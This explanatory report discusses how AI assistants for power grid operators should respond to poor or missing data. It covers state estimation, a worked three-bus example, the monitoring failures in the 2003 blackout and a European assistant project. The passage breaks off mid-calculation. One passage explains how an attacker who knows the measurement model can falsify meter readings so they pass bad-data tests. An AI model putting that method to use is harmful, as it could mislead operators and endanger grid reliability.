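# How AI assistants for power grid operators should behave when input data are poor or missing

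## How grid operators know the state of the grid

An AI assistant for power grid operators is software that monitors the condition of a high-voltage network and recommends actions, such as taking a line out of service or moving production from one power station to another. The operator decides what to do and carries it out. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, argues that such machine-learning tools can help operators make faster, better-informed decisions in critical moments.

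An assistant's recommendations depend on an estimate of the grid's state, because nobody observes the state of a large grid directly. Control-room software computes the estimate from thousands of readings and a model of the network. The readings can be late, missing or wrong, and the model can be out of date or wrong, so designers have to decide what the assistant should do in those cases.

### What operators watch for

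A transmission operator runs the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to regional networks and large consumers. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the work from inside RTE, the French transmission operator. Control-room staff manage the flows on the lines, fit planned maintenance around them and, above all, prevent blackouts that start with congestion. A line is congested when its flow exceeds its safe limit or operators expect it to. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protection equipment may disconnect it. The power it carried then shifts at once to other lines, which may also overload. Operators therefore look one failure ahead, because losing a single line can push a grid that is now within its limits beyond them.

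A remedial action is a step that relieves such a problem. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires each transmission operator in the European Union to prepare and activate these actions for its own network. Operators can reroute power by changing how lines are connected, raise or lower production, cut consumption by a few percent, or charge and discharge batteries. Switching takes effect quickly, but a power station may need hours to start, so some actions have to begin before the problem occurs. Marot and colleagues report that operators mostly search for solutions by hand, test them in a simulator and rely heavily on experience. An assistant would take over part of that search. They define an assistant as something that helps with some of the operator's tasks while the human remains responsible, which distinguishes it from automation. The main dangers they identify are that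 operators may come to rely on it too much and lose the skill to work without it.

### From the substation to the assistant

Instruments at substations measure voltages, currents and power flows, and contacts register whether each breaker is open or closed. A small computer on site, the remote terminal unit, sends these values to the control centre every few seconds. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the system that collects these values and sends commands back. Many grids also have phasor measurement units (PMUs), newer instruments that report 30 to 60 times a second and stamp each reading with satellite time.

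SCADA sends its data to the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that estimates the grid's state and runs studies on that estimate. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes this process in a reference document in its *RSTC Agenda September 11 2024* (2024). SCADA passes breaker positions, transformer settings, flows and voltages to the state estimator, the program that finds the voltages and flows that best fit the available measurements and the grid model. The estimator calculates the voltage at every bus (a network node, typically a substation), including buses without a meter. Contingency analysis then uses this result to simulate the loss of one line or generator after another and list the limits that each loss would breach. An assistant then reads the estimated state, and perhaps the contingency results, and proposes a remedial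 action.

A failure early in the chain disables what follows. Without SCADA, operators can no longer see breakers and flows or switch anything remotely. Without the state estimator, they keep the direct readings but lose the calculated values, and contingency analysis stops because it has no valid starting point. NERC counted 263 events between 2019 and 2023 in which companies lost one or more of these functions for at least 30 minutes. The average event lasted about 73 minutes. In 140 of them, the control centre lost monitoring or control completely. Another 89 affected the state estimator or contingency analysis, and software problems caused 49 of those. There were probably more partial failures than NERC counted, because companies no longer had to report them from April 2019 on. None of the 263 events caused any customer to lose power, but a failed state estimator contributed to the August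 2003 blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

An EMS can also produce poor results while it is running. ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026) lists "unacceptable state estimator or contingency analysis solutions" as an example of lost monitoring, alongside broken communication with a substation. Either problem can leave an operator without the reliable information needed to make a decision.

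### Fitting a state to readings that disagree

Measurements from a real grid never agree exactly. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (Giannakis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2013) describes how local staff in the 1960s read the meters and phoned the values to a control centre, where engineers tried to solve the circuit equations for the voltages. The equations never had a solution, because the readings came from slightly different moments, the instruments were imprecise and the model was approximate. Fred Schweppe and others proposed finding the voltages that best fit the readings instead, and control rooms have more or less worked that way ever since.

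The usual model is

z = h(x) + e

where z is the list of m measurements, x is the state (the n unknown voltage magnitudes and angles), h stands for the circuit equations that give the readings perfect meters would show in state x, and e is the error. Weighted least squares picks the state that minimises

J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i's error, so a more precise meter has more influence on the result. For physical meters, σᵢ comes from the manufacturer's noise specifications, as *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability* (2026) notes. The residual is the difference between a reading and its fitted value.

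Because h is not linear, the program starts from a guess, replaces the equations with a linear approximation, solves it and repeats. Giannakis and colleagues warn that the outcome can depend on the first guess and that the procedure may never settle on an answer. Bad readings can also prevent it from settling, according to *pandapower* (2017), which describes an open-source program for grid calculations. When an estimator stops without an answer, the operator can at least see that it has stopped.

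Before estimating the state of the grid, the program must check observability, which is whether the available measurements are enough to determine the state of all or part of the grid. In the linear approximation h(x) = Hx, the grid is observable if the matrix H has full column rank once one bus serves as the reference for the angles, which means that no two different states produce the same readings. A grid that is not observable as a whole can still contain observable islands, areas where the measurements determine the internal flows. The program must repeat the check while the grid is running because instruments fail, messages arrive late and the network changes.

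Redundancy is the surplus of measurements over unknowns, m − n. With no surplus, the estimator can calculate a state, but there are no extra measurements to check it against. When there are too few readings to calculate a state, engineers add pseudo-measurements, which are forecast loads, scheduled production or values from past data. The estimator treats these like readings but gives them a large σ.

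### A grid of three buses

A very small grid is enough to show what these checks can and cannot do. Take a triangle of three buses with an identical line along each side. A power station at bus 1 produces 1.3 units (a unit might be 100 megawatts), consumers at bus 2 take 0.2, and consumers at bus 3 take 1.1. Giannakis and colleagues derive a linear approximation, the "DC model", that neglects resistance and assumes equal voltage magnitudes and small angle differences. The flow on a line is then the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance. With every reactance equal to 1,

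P₁₂ = θ₁ − θ₂,  P₂₃ = θ₂ − θ₃,  P₁₃ = θ₁ − θ₃

and so P₁₂ + P₂₃ must equal P₁₃. The true flows are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, which obey the rule. Bus 1 is the reference, which leaves two unknown angles and three readings to find them with.

Now let the meter on line 1–3 read 1.1. The readings miss the rule by 0.3. With equal weights the estimator minimises

(0.5 − P₁₂)² + (0.3 − P₂₃)² + (1.1 − P₁₂ − P₂₃)²

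Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2P₁₂ + P₂₃ = 1.6 and P₁₂ + 2P₂₃ = 1.4, so the fitted flows are 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. One bad meter has made all three wrong, and each residual has size 0.1.

The error grows in contingency analysis. Suppose every line can carry 1.4. In the true state, the grid survives any single line failure because no remaining line would carry more than 1.3. But the fitted flows imply that bus 1 produces 1.6, all of which would have to leave on line 1–2 if line 1–3 failed. Contingency analysis would report an overload, and an assistant would propose an unnecessary cut to production at bus 1.

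Estimators have two standard tests for such errors. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) gives the usual order: check observability, fit the state, recalculate what each meter should have read, then apply a chi-square test and remove the worst reading if the test fails. The chi-square test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by σ². For good meters with Gaussian errors, this total follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, which is 1 here, and would exceed 6.6 only one time in a hundred. If σ is 0.05, the total is 12, so the test detects the error. With less accurate meters, where σ is 0.2, the total would be 0.75 and the same bad reading would pass.

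Finding the culprit is the job of the normalised-residual test, which *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) sets out step by step. Raw residuals are not comparable with one another, because the fit follows some readings more closely than others. The program therefore divides each residual by its own expected standard deviation, the square root of the matching diagonal entry of

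Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ

where R holds the error variances of the meters. If the largest result exceeds a threshold (3 is a common choice), the program deletes that reading and fits again. In the triangle every diagonal entry equals σ²/3, and all three normalised residuals come out at 3.5. The test cannot locate the error. The readings fit equally well with a meter on line 1–3 that reads 0.3 too high and with a meter on either of the other lines that reads 0.3 too low. Should the program delete the correct reading on line 1–2, the remaining two would put the flow there at 0.8, further from the truth than before.

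Adding a meter on the load at bus 2 breaks the tie. It reads 0.2, which should equal P₁₂ − P₂₃. The fitted flows stay at 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, but the normalised residuals are now 2.4 for each of the two good line meters, 3.5 for line 1–3 and zero for the load. The program deletes the faulty line 1–3 reading, fits again and recovers the true flows.

If the reading on line 1–3 disappears from the original three, the other two still give its flow, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, but there is no longer a third reading to check them against. Engineers call such readings critical measurements. Their residuals are always zero, and Giannakis and colleagues observe that the operator has to trust them blindly. If the meter on line 1–2 drifted to 0.8, the estimator would report 0.8 there and 1.1 on line 1–3, and the error would not show up in the residuals. If two readings are lost, the state can no longer be determined.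 For example, if only the reading of 0.8 on line 1–3 remains, the flows on the other two lines could be 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.7. A forecast of the load at bus 2, used as a pseudo-measurement, would restore observability. A forecast of 0.2 would give the correct flows, but a forecast of 0.4 would give 0.6 and 0.2, and the residuals would be zero in both cases.

### How data go wrong

Degraded data is input that is missing, stale, noisy, wrong or inconsistent with the grid model. These faults show up differently in an estimator's output, and some do not show up at all. The following results are for the triangle with its three line meters, with flows listed in the order 1–2, 2–3, 1–3.

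| Situation | True flows | Readings | Fitted flows | Size of each residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.52, 0.29, 0.78 | 0.51, 0.28, 0.79 | 0.01 |
| One wrong reading | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.3, 1.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.1 |
| All readings stale after load at bus 3 rises by 0.6 | 0.7, 0.5, 1.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 | 0 |
| Two falsified readings | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.3, 1.0 | 0 |
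| Line 1–3 open, but closed in the model | 1.3, 1.1, 0 | 1.3, 1.1, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.8 |

Least squares handles noise well. A missing reading is harder to replace, but the software can usually detect that it is missing. Stale readings are harder to detect, because the residual test compares readings with each other, and three readings from the same past moment agree perfectly. If only the meter on line 1–3 had updated, the mismatch would look just like a faulty meter, and the software might discard the fresh reading. Only time stamps and quality flags can distinguish these cases. On the local networks that deliver power to homes, delay is normal. *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability* considers networks with a few fast instruments and many smart meters that report late. The state is then not observable at the time, although an engineer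 could reconstruct it afterwards, and the paper proposes learning pseudo-measurements to fill the gap.

A meter may also be wrong by a constant factor. *A Learning-Driven Stochastic Hybrid System Framework for Detecting Unobservable Contingencies* (2025) simulates a five-bus grid in which one PMU has a scaling error of 1.10. The grid itself stays stable and the error may not trigger an alarm, but it can distort the estimator's output and everything that depends on it. Some developers are looking for a check that does not depend on redundancy. INRIM, Italy's national metrology institute, hosts a European project that plans to flag unreliable readings in real time by comparing them with a profile built by machine learning from reliable data. This method might catch a drifting critical meter, but it might also flag accurate readings of a rare grid condition.

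An attacker who knows H can falsify readings in a way that passes the residual test. The attacker adds a pattern that some other state would have produced, and the fit moves to that state with no residual left over. In the triangle, this requires falsifying two meters. Giannakis and colleagues caution that most analyses assume the linear model and that the attacker would need to know the full configuration of the system. On a real grid, which is not linear, the attacker would also need to track the grid's changing state.

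A wrong switch position in the model can spoil the estimate even when every meter is right. In the table's last case, line 1–3 has opened and all the power now travels through bus 2. The estimator's model still has the line closed, so it returns exactly the flows from before the outage, including 0.5 on a line that carries 1.3. The residuals are so large that the data fail the chi-square test, and *pandapower* lists a mismatch between topology and measurements among the errors this test can detect. But deleting suspect readings, which helps when a meter is wrong, makes this estimate worse. If the program deletes the reading of zero on line 1–3, the two remaining readings lead it to estimate a flow of 2.4 on a line that carries nothing. Giannakis and colleagues say that topology errors are easy to detect in this way but hard to identify, that control centres do not monitor every breaker, and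 that the status they receive may be false. One remedy, generalised state estimation, treats the status of doubtful breakers as additional unknowns, which requires still more redundancy in the measurements.

Keeping the model current is a large task. *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System* (2026) uses data from a U.S. grid with thousands of buses, whose connections changed repeatedly over six months through maintenance, switching and seasonal adjustments. It analyzes only the dominant configuration from mid-July to mid-August. Such changes are a serious obstacle for an estimator that is itself a neural network. According to *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025), an ordinary deep network cannot account for an opened line or a failed PMU, and retraining takes minutes, which may be too long.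 NERC urges companies to update their models promptly after any change in the field, since an estimator with an outdated model fails to solve or gives incorrect results.

Operators have no formula for deciding when to stop trusting the estimate. ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional partner bodies, poses this as an open question to grid companies in its presentation *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper August 2021* (2023). It also asks them how they tell a data problem from a model problem, which is the difficulty with the opened line.

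### Agents that learn to operate a grid

Many experimental assistants are reinforcement-learning agents. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition. At each time step, the agent observes its environment and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, the agent learns a policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. On a grid, the observation contains flows, loads, production and switch positions. The actions are remedial actions, and the reward might fall with overloads and with the cost of relieving them.

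In the simplest version, the agent observes the true state. Mussi and colleagues also describe a partially observable version, which covers degraded data. In this version, the agent receives only an observation o that depends on the hidden state through a probability O(o|s′, a), where s′ is the new state and a is the action that led to it. By definition, a policy returns an action for every input, however corrupt. Most grid agents can choose to do nothing, but that leaves the grid as it is without telling the operator that the data are too poor to judge. Designers who want an assistant to give this warning have to build it in.

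Researchers train and test these agents mostly in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator developed at RTE. It simulates days or weeks of grid operation, commonly in five-minute steps. Loads and renewable production follow prepared time series, lines fail or go out for maintenance, and the program recalculates all flows after each action. A line that stays overloaded for several steps disconnects automatically, and the run ends early if the grid can no longer supply its consumers. In the standard setting, the agent receives complete and exact observations, with no meter errors or estimator in between. A good score there doesn't show how an agent would behave on degraded data, so some researchers have tested agents on deliberately corrupted inputs.

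### Five possible responses

Human operators already have procedures for poor data. NERC requires an assessment of actual and potential conditions at least every 30 minutes, even when tools are impaired, and its *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) suggests ways to do this. If some readings are missing but the programs still solve, operators can let the state estimator compensate and, if necessary, get switch positions and flows by telephone. If the programs fail as well, they can turn to a neighbouring control centre whose tools still cover the area, or run offline studies with the remaining real-time data. After a complete loss of SCADA, they may send people to critical substations to read the instruments.

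An assistant has five broad options, which can be combined. The triangle with its reading of 1.1 shows how they differ. The first option is to estimate, by accepting the fitted state or replacing a doubtful value with a forecast, and then advise as usual. This works with the extra meter at bus 2, because the estimator finds and removes the error. Without that meter, the assistant recommends a pointless cut in production. The second option is to make the same recommendation but warn the operator that the readings disagree by 0.3 and that the overload may not be real. The operator then has a recommendation to act on but must judge how much the warning matters, possibly within minutes.

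Abstention means giving no recommendation because it would be too unreliable. This avoids the pointless cut, but it would also withhold help if the overload were real, and an operator may take silence to mean that all is well. With an inaccuracy alarm, the assistant instead tells the operator that its picture of the grid is unreliable, though this takes the operator's attention, possibly at a busy time. The assistant can also ask for data. In the triangle, the load at bus 2 would be enough to show which meter is wrong, and someone at the substation could read it out over the phone. On a grid with thousands of buses, the assistant would first have to work out which reading to ask for, and the answer would have to arrive in time to be used.

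## The 2003 blackout: monitoring tools that failed without saying so

Shortly after four o'clock on the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a cascade of line and generator failures cut power to an area of about 50 million people in eight U.S. states and Ontario. Parts of the United States did not get power back for four days. Earlier that afternoon, staff in one American control room had taken most of an hour to find the line status that was stopping their state estimator, and operators in another did not know that their alarms had stopped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs minute by minute what operators could and could not see.

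FirstEnergy ran the high-voltage network around Cleveland and Akron in northern Ohio. Its reliability coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), monitored several companies' grids across a region and was responsible for warning them of dangers they might miss. FirstEnergy and MISO both lost important tools that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

### The coordinator's state estimator

MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and contingency analysis less often, though it considered both programs still under development. At about 12:15 the estimator's solution differed from the measurements by more than the acceptable error. A 230-kilovolt line owned by the utility Cinergy was out of service, but the estimator's model still showed it in service, the same mistake as with the opened line in the three-bus grid. MISO received line statuses over a regional data network or direct links,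 and these should have passed into the estimator automatically. That required consistent equipment names and an instruction linking each status to the model, which nobody had yet set up for the Cinergy line.

An analyst corrected the status by hand and obtained a good estimate at 13:00 and a contingency analysis at 13:07. While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. MISO's estimate was correct for 13:00 but was no longer being updated.

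At 14:02 a 345-kilovolt line in southern Ohio, Stuart–Atlanta, touched a tree and disconnected. The line was in the area of another coordinator, PJM, and its status wasn't automatically linked to MISO's estimator either. MISO's staff discovered the forgotten trigger at about 14:40 and switched it on, but this time the estimator failed to solve. An engineer suspected Stuart–Atlanta, but at 15:09 MISO's operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service. The engineer spent another twenty minutes trying to fit the measurements to a model that showed it in service. Around 15:30 the operator phoned PJM and learned that the line was out. With the correct status the estimator solved, and contingency analysis followed at 15:41.

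Accounts differ on when automatic operation resumed. The task force gives 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the standards body's investigation, says that contingency analysis did not work properly in automatic mode until after the blackout. A sidebar in the task force's report says that MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations around 15:00, although by the main account the estimator was not solving then.

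The Stuart–Atlanta line's outage had no significant effect on flows around Cleveland, but the line's wrong status prevented an estimate for the whole region, and the forgotten trigger delayed discovery of the error. Had the estimator been running every five minutes, the mismatch would have appeared by about 14:07 instead of 14:40. If the repair had still taken as long, contingency analysis would have returned at about 15:08, three minutes after FirstEnergy lost its first major line.

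### FirstEnergy's alarms stop

A control room receives far more values than anyone can watch, so the EMS sounds an alarm when a breaker changes position or a value crosses a limit. FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The company's later analysis suggests that the alarm program stalled on a single event, and that new events piled up behind it until they overflowed the memory reserved for them. Engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

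Between 14:20 and 14:25, some of the company's remote terminals in substations stopped working. At 14:41 the main server running the alarm program failed, and the system moved everything on it, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup, which failed at 14:54. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. The strip charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

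Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who worked on the problem without telling the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server. Its startup diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they considered the repair complete, although the alarm program was still frozen. They learned of the alarm problem only at 15:42, when an operator told them. By then a full restart looked too risky because the grid was precarious and the operators would have lost their remaining functions for an unknown time.

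The EMS still generally collected valid readings and sent them to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility. Operators who knew the alarms had failed could have checked the displays by hand, though slowly.

### What operators made of the missing alarms

FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines in 36 minutes, and each had touched a tree.

| Time | Line lost | Flow as share of emergency rating | FirstEnergy's control room | MISO's control room |
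|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | No alarm | Breaker changes on screen, with no link to the line |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | No alarm | Overload alarm, then a call to FirstEnergy at 15:36 |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | No alarm; AEP phoned at 15:45 | Contingency analysis working again at 15:41 |

The Star–South Canton line had already tripped and reconnected at 14:27. AEP, which owned the other end, phoned FirstEnergy about it at 14:32. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for the event, and its operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant to his system. Later, the company's eastern control centre asked about possible line trips, the Perry nuclear plant reported what looked like trips nearby, and MISO and PJM called about possible overloads. The task force concludes that the operators unknowingly used outdated information to discount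 what others told them.

Operators understandably tend to trust a screen that covers the whole network over a caller who sees only one edge of it. But a lack of alarms is evidence that the grid is normal only while the alarm system works, and nobody had checked that it did.

The silence itself was a clue. NERC notes that the operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm program, and that scores of routine alarms would arrive in such a period on a typical day. Suppose that means 40. If alarms came independently and at a constant rate, the chance of receiving none in t minutes would be

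P(no alarm) = e^(−40t/90)

which for 15 minutes is about 1 in 800. Real alarms come in bursts, so long gaps are more common than the formula implies. Even so, a simple timer could have drawn attention to the silence at about 14:30, half an hour before Harding–Chamberlin failed.

Without a working estimator, MISO relied on its flowgate monitoring tool, which tracked selected groups of lines. The tool took its list of outages from a NERC data exchange that some companies updated only once a day. After 15:05 it therefore calculated flows as though Harding–Chamberlin were still in service, and it wrongly predicted no overload if Hanna–Juniper failed. According to NERC, the tool would have identified the danger as early as 15:10 if it had had the correct status. Hanna–Juniper failed at 15:32, four minutes before MISO phoned FirstEnergy to discuss what would happen if the line tripped.

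AEP and PJM meanwhile planned a remedial action without knowing that Hanna–Juniper was out. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to prepare a 350-megawatt cut in scheduled power transfers to relieve Star–South Canton. Most such cuts were between 25 and 50 megawatts, so the operators stopped to confirm why AEP needed such a large one, and the line tripped before they had finished. The investigators later calculated that the cut would have had little effect, because most of the flow was serving local consumers. Only disconnecting a large number of consumers around Cleveland would have relieved the line.

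### What each failure would mean for an assistant

When an estimator does not solve, as MISO's did not after 14:40, software can easily detect the missing result. The risk is that the assistant will use an old estimate instead. MISO's 13:00 estimate, for example, still showed the Stuart–Atlanta line and Eastlake 5, a large generating unit that shut down at 13:31, as in service. It would be safer for the assistant to raise an inaccuracy alarm and request the missing status. The answer to such a request can also be wrong. MISO's own operator first gave a false answer, and a call to the coordinator responsible for the line settled the matter. An assistant should therefore check any answer against the other data, as it would a reading. Here, the estimator's repeated failure to solve with Stuart–Atlanta modelled as in service was evidence that the operator's answer was wrong.

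A tool that solves on wrong inputs is more dangerous than one that gives no results, because its results look complete and plausible. An assistant relying on the flowgate tool after 15:05 would have had no reason to recommend anything about Hanna–Juniper. Sometimes the tool's output includes a warning. The 12:15 estimate came with a large mismatch, which an assistant that read only the flows and voltages would have missed. An assistant should pass such a warning to the operator or abstain. In other cases, the error appears only when software compares two sources. MISO's SCADA data already contained the breaker changes at Harding–Chamberlin while its flowgate tool still had the line in service.

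A tool fails silently when it stops working but operators see what they would see if it were working and the grid were quiet. FirstEnergy's alarms failed this way, and MISO's estimator was in a similar condition between 13:07 and 14:40. An assistant that starts its analysis when an alarm arrives would never have started. One that read the last stored values would have found steady flows and no new congestion, and might have advised the operator with high confidence to do nothing. The residual test would not have exposed the problem, just as it did not expose the stale readings in the three-bus grid.

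Checking when each reading was taken, when the estimator last ran and when the last alarm came in helps reveal silent failures. FirstEnergy's restart at 15:08 shows that confirming a program is running is not enough. Sending a test event all the way to the operator's screen would have revealed that the alarm program was frozen. The assistant needs the same kind of test, because an operator cannot tell whether a silent assistant is abstaining or has crashed.

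An assistant that read FirstEnergy's SCADA data directly, without depending on the alarm program, might have found the open line at 15:05 that afternoon. It is less clear whether it could have calculated the consequences, because the task force could not determine whether FirstEnergy's own estimator was receiving accurate statuses.

### Trees, training and coordination

NERC sorts the causes of the blackout into three groups: FirstEnergy's lack of awareness, its overgrown trees, and the weak support it received from the coordinators. It judges that every cause on its list was necessary and that all of them together were sufficient, so software failures alone did not cause the blackout. The list omits the crash of the alarm program but includes the lack of any means to detect the crash, the IT staff's failure to tell the operators or test the alarms after the restart, the lack of an alternative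 overview display, and the lack of regular contingency analysis.

Overgrown trees are at least as plausible a cause of the blackout as the failed monitoring. The Harding–Chamberlin line was carrying less than half its rated flow when it tripped, so the cause was a tree that had grown too tall, not overheating. NERC considers it extremely unlikely that the three lines would have failed so close together in calm weather if FirstEnergy had kept the trees clear. FirstEnergy's five-year clearing cycle was normal for the industry, though a study for the task force found that normal practice needed significant improvement. Clearing the trees would have prevented this sequence of outages, but the area would still have been at risk of voltage collapse if the Perry nuclear plant had shut down that afternoon.

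Working alarms would not have been enough either. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis, and it ran none after losing Eastlake 5, when its alarms were still working. With working alarms, its operators would have known that the Harding–Chamberlin line was open, but not what the next failure would do.

It is also uncertain whether they would have acted on better information. The task force's simulation showed that disconnecting 500 megawatts of consumption around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the loss of the Sammis–Star line at 16:05:57, though it might not have saved Star–South Canton, which was already touching a tree. NERC considers the cascade difficult or impossible to stop once Sammis–Star had failed. Operators had the authority to disconnect consumers but rarely needed to, and NERC lists inadequate emergency training among the factors this blackout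 shared with earlier ones. PJM was aware of a possible overload on Sammis–Star as early as 15:48, but it and MISO had no effective procedure for handling a danger that one of them saw in the other's area.

The operators therefore lost about an hour to the monitoring failures, between the first of the three line losses and the loss of Sammis–Star. Better tools would have given them a chance to use that hour, though they might not have used it well.

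### How often control rooms lose these tools now

Control rooms still lose these functions regularly. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 EMS events in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the trend since 2020 is downward. In 27 of the 42, a company completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid. Ten affected state estimation or contingency analysis, up from six in 2023. None led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or supply to customers, which supports the view that failed tools rarely cause a blackout without other problems on the grid.

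Between 2020 and 2024, companies reported 231 events that lasted more than 30 minutes. The average outage in that period was 77 minutes, longer than the hour between the losses of Harding–Chamberlin and Sammis–Star. NERC puts overall EMS availability at 99.992%, but an assistant that depends on the EMS has to be ready for outages, which may coincide with an emergency. The figures also leave out errors that nobody noticed, such as an estimator solving on a wrong model for an afternoon.

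Software faults such as bugs, modelling errors and corrupted databases were the largest cause over the five years, followed by communications and maintenance. Outside communication providers caused only 13 of the 231 events, and Texas RE (2026), the regional reliability body for Texas, lists no such events there in 2025.

Problems with data from neighbouring grids were the main contributor to the ten losses of state estimation or contingency analysis in 2024, and MISO's engineer would have recognised them. Many companies have extended their models to cover these grids so that they can see the effects of outages there. This exposes the models to inaccurate data points, wrong topology and communication faults from outside the company's own area. NERC encourages companies to tell their neighbours well in advance when they add or remove equipment, so that the neighbours can update their models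 and match each incoming value to the right point.

NERC also describes two newer patterns among the complete losses. Some companies with EMS servers at one control centre and operators at another lost everything when the connection between the two broke, sometimes because a software licence had expired. Another company replaced a failed satellite clock, configured the network's time service incorrectly, and lost all monitoring and control. Even if the EMS kept running, a clock error could mislead an assistant by making stale readings look fresh. NERC advises companies to verify both the date and the time whenever they change a time source, and to make sure that no single failure can disable time synchronisation.

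## A European specification for an assistant that cannot see the whole grid

On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, MISO recovered its state estimate only after its operator phoned PJM and learned that the Stuart–Atlanta line was out. AI4REALNET, a European research project, aims to include this kind of exchange in the design of an AI assistant. When the assistant lacks data, the operator finds out what is missing and enters it.

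The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Ricardo Bessa of INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto, coordinates it. He puts the budget at just under €4 million in *AINETUS*, a slide presentation from early 2026. The partners include two grid operators, RTE and TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and part of the German one. Railway companies and an air traffic control organisation also take part, because their staff make similar decisions under similar time pressure. The industrial partners wrote two use cases for each of the three kinds of network. Each use case describes a job the AI should do and gives the researchers a way to test their software.

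### The same assistant with good and poor data

The first use case for power grids, described in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025), is an assistant that helps with congestion. The operator monitors the grid at five-minute intervals, ideally looking a few hours ahead, while the software flags situations that need attention. When the operator selects a problem, the assistant recommends a remedial action and gives its predicted effect and a confidence level. The operator then accepts it, asks for more information, or looks for a different action, either by hand in a simulator or with a program that explores alternatives. The project's position paper, by Mussi and colleagues, adds that the assistant draws on SCADA and the EMS and should not send so many alerts that operators lose focus.

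The second use case, "Sim2Real", covers the assistant's move from simulation to real operation, where it no longer has the perfect observations available in Grid2Op. Mussi and colleagues divide the use case into two branches. In one, the data are noisy and partly missing, and the assistant has to cope with the uncertainty, which amounts to estimating, perhaps with a warning. In the other, data limitations "prevent full autonomy" and the operator supplies the missing information, so the assistant is in effect asking for data. In their position paper, Mussi and colleagues mention neither abstention nor an inaccuracy alarm for this use case.

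The Enlit World trade news article *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes the second branch differently, saying that the assistant alerts the operator when data limitations prevent full autonomy. An alert differs from a request for data because only a request identifies the missing value, though one message could do both.

"Full autonomy" is an odd phrase for an assistant that only advises. It makes most sense if it means finishing the analysis without the operator's help. The phrase may come from the project's wider plans. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full human control with AI support, joint decision-making, and full AI control, in which the operator directs programs that carry out simple tasks on their own. If a fault occurs under full AI control, the system must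 be able to fall back to a lower level of automation so that people can intervene in detail.

Bessa and colleagues delivered the formal specification as a separate report in 2024. A short summary of AI4REALNET's founding document, *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures*, mentions formal use-case specifications and quantitative and qualitative performance indicators. The position paper describes the second use case in one bullet point and leaves most of the practical questions unanswered.

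| Question | Congestion use case | Simulation-to-reality use case |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the assistant? | The software flags a problem or the operator notices one | Noisy or missing data, with no threshold |
| What does it report? | A remedial action, its predicted effect and a confidence level | Open |
| Does an alarm replace the recommendation? | No, alerts come with confidence levels and lead to recommendations | Open, though Enlit World mentions an alert |
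| What does the operator do? | Accepts, asks for more or looks for another action | Supplies missing information in the second branch |
| How do researchers measure success? | Among other things, by how much corrupted inputs reduce performance | Open |

### One substation stops reporting

The three-bus grid can show how the two branches might work in practice, though this example does not come from the project. Bus 1 produces 1.3, bus 2 consumes 0.2, bus 3 consumes 1.1, and every line can carry 1.4. Suppose the meters for lines 1–2 and 2–3 are in the substation at bus 2. At 17:20 the remote terminal unit there fails, and the control room loses both readings and the breaker positions. Only the reading of 0.8 on line 1–3 remains. A storm is due to reach that line at 18:00, so the operator needs to know whether the grid could survive losing it.

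The breaker positions are fairly easy to infer. If line 1–2 had opened, line 1–3 would now carry 1.3, and if line 2–3 had opened, it would carry 1.1. A steady reading of 0.8 suggests that both are still closed.

The load at bus 2 is harder. Call it d. Since P₁₂ + P₂₃ = 0.8 and P₁₂ − P₂₃ = d, the flow on line 1–2 is (0.8 + d)/2. If line 1–3 failed, line 1–2 would have to carry everything that bus 1 produces:

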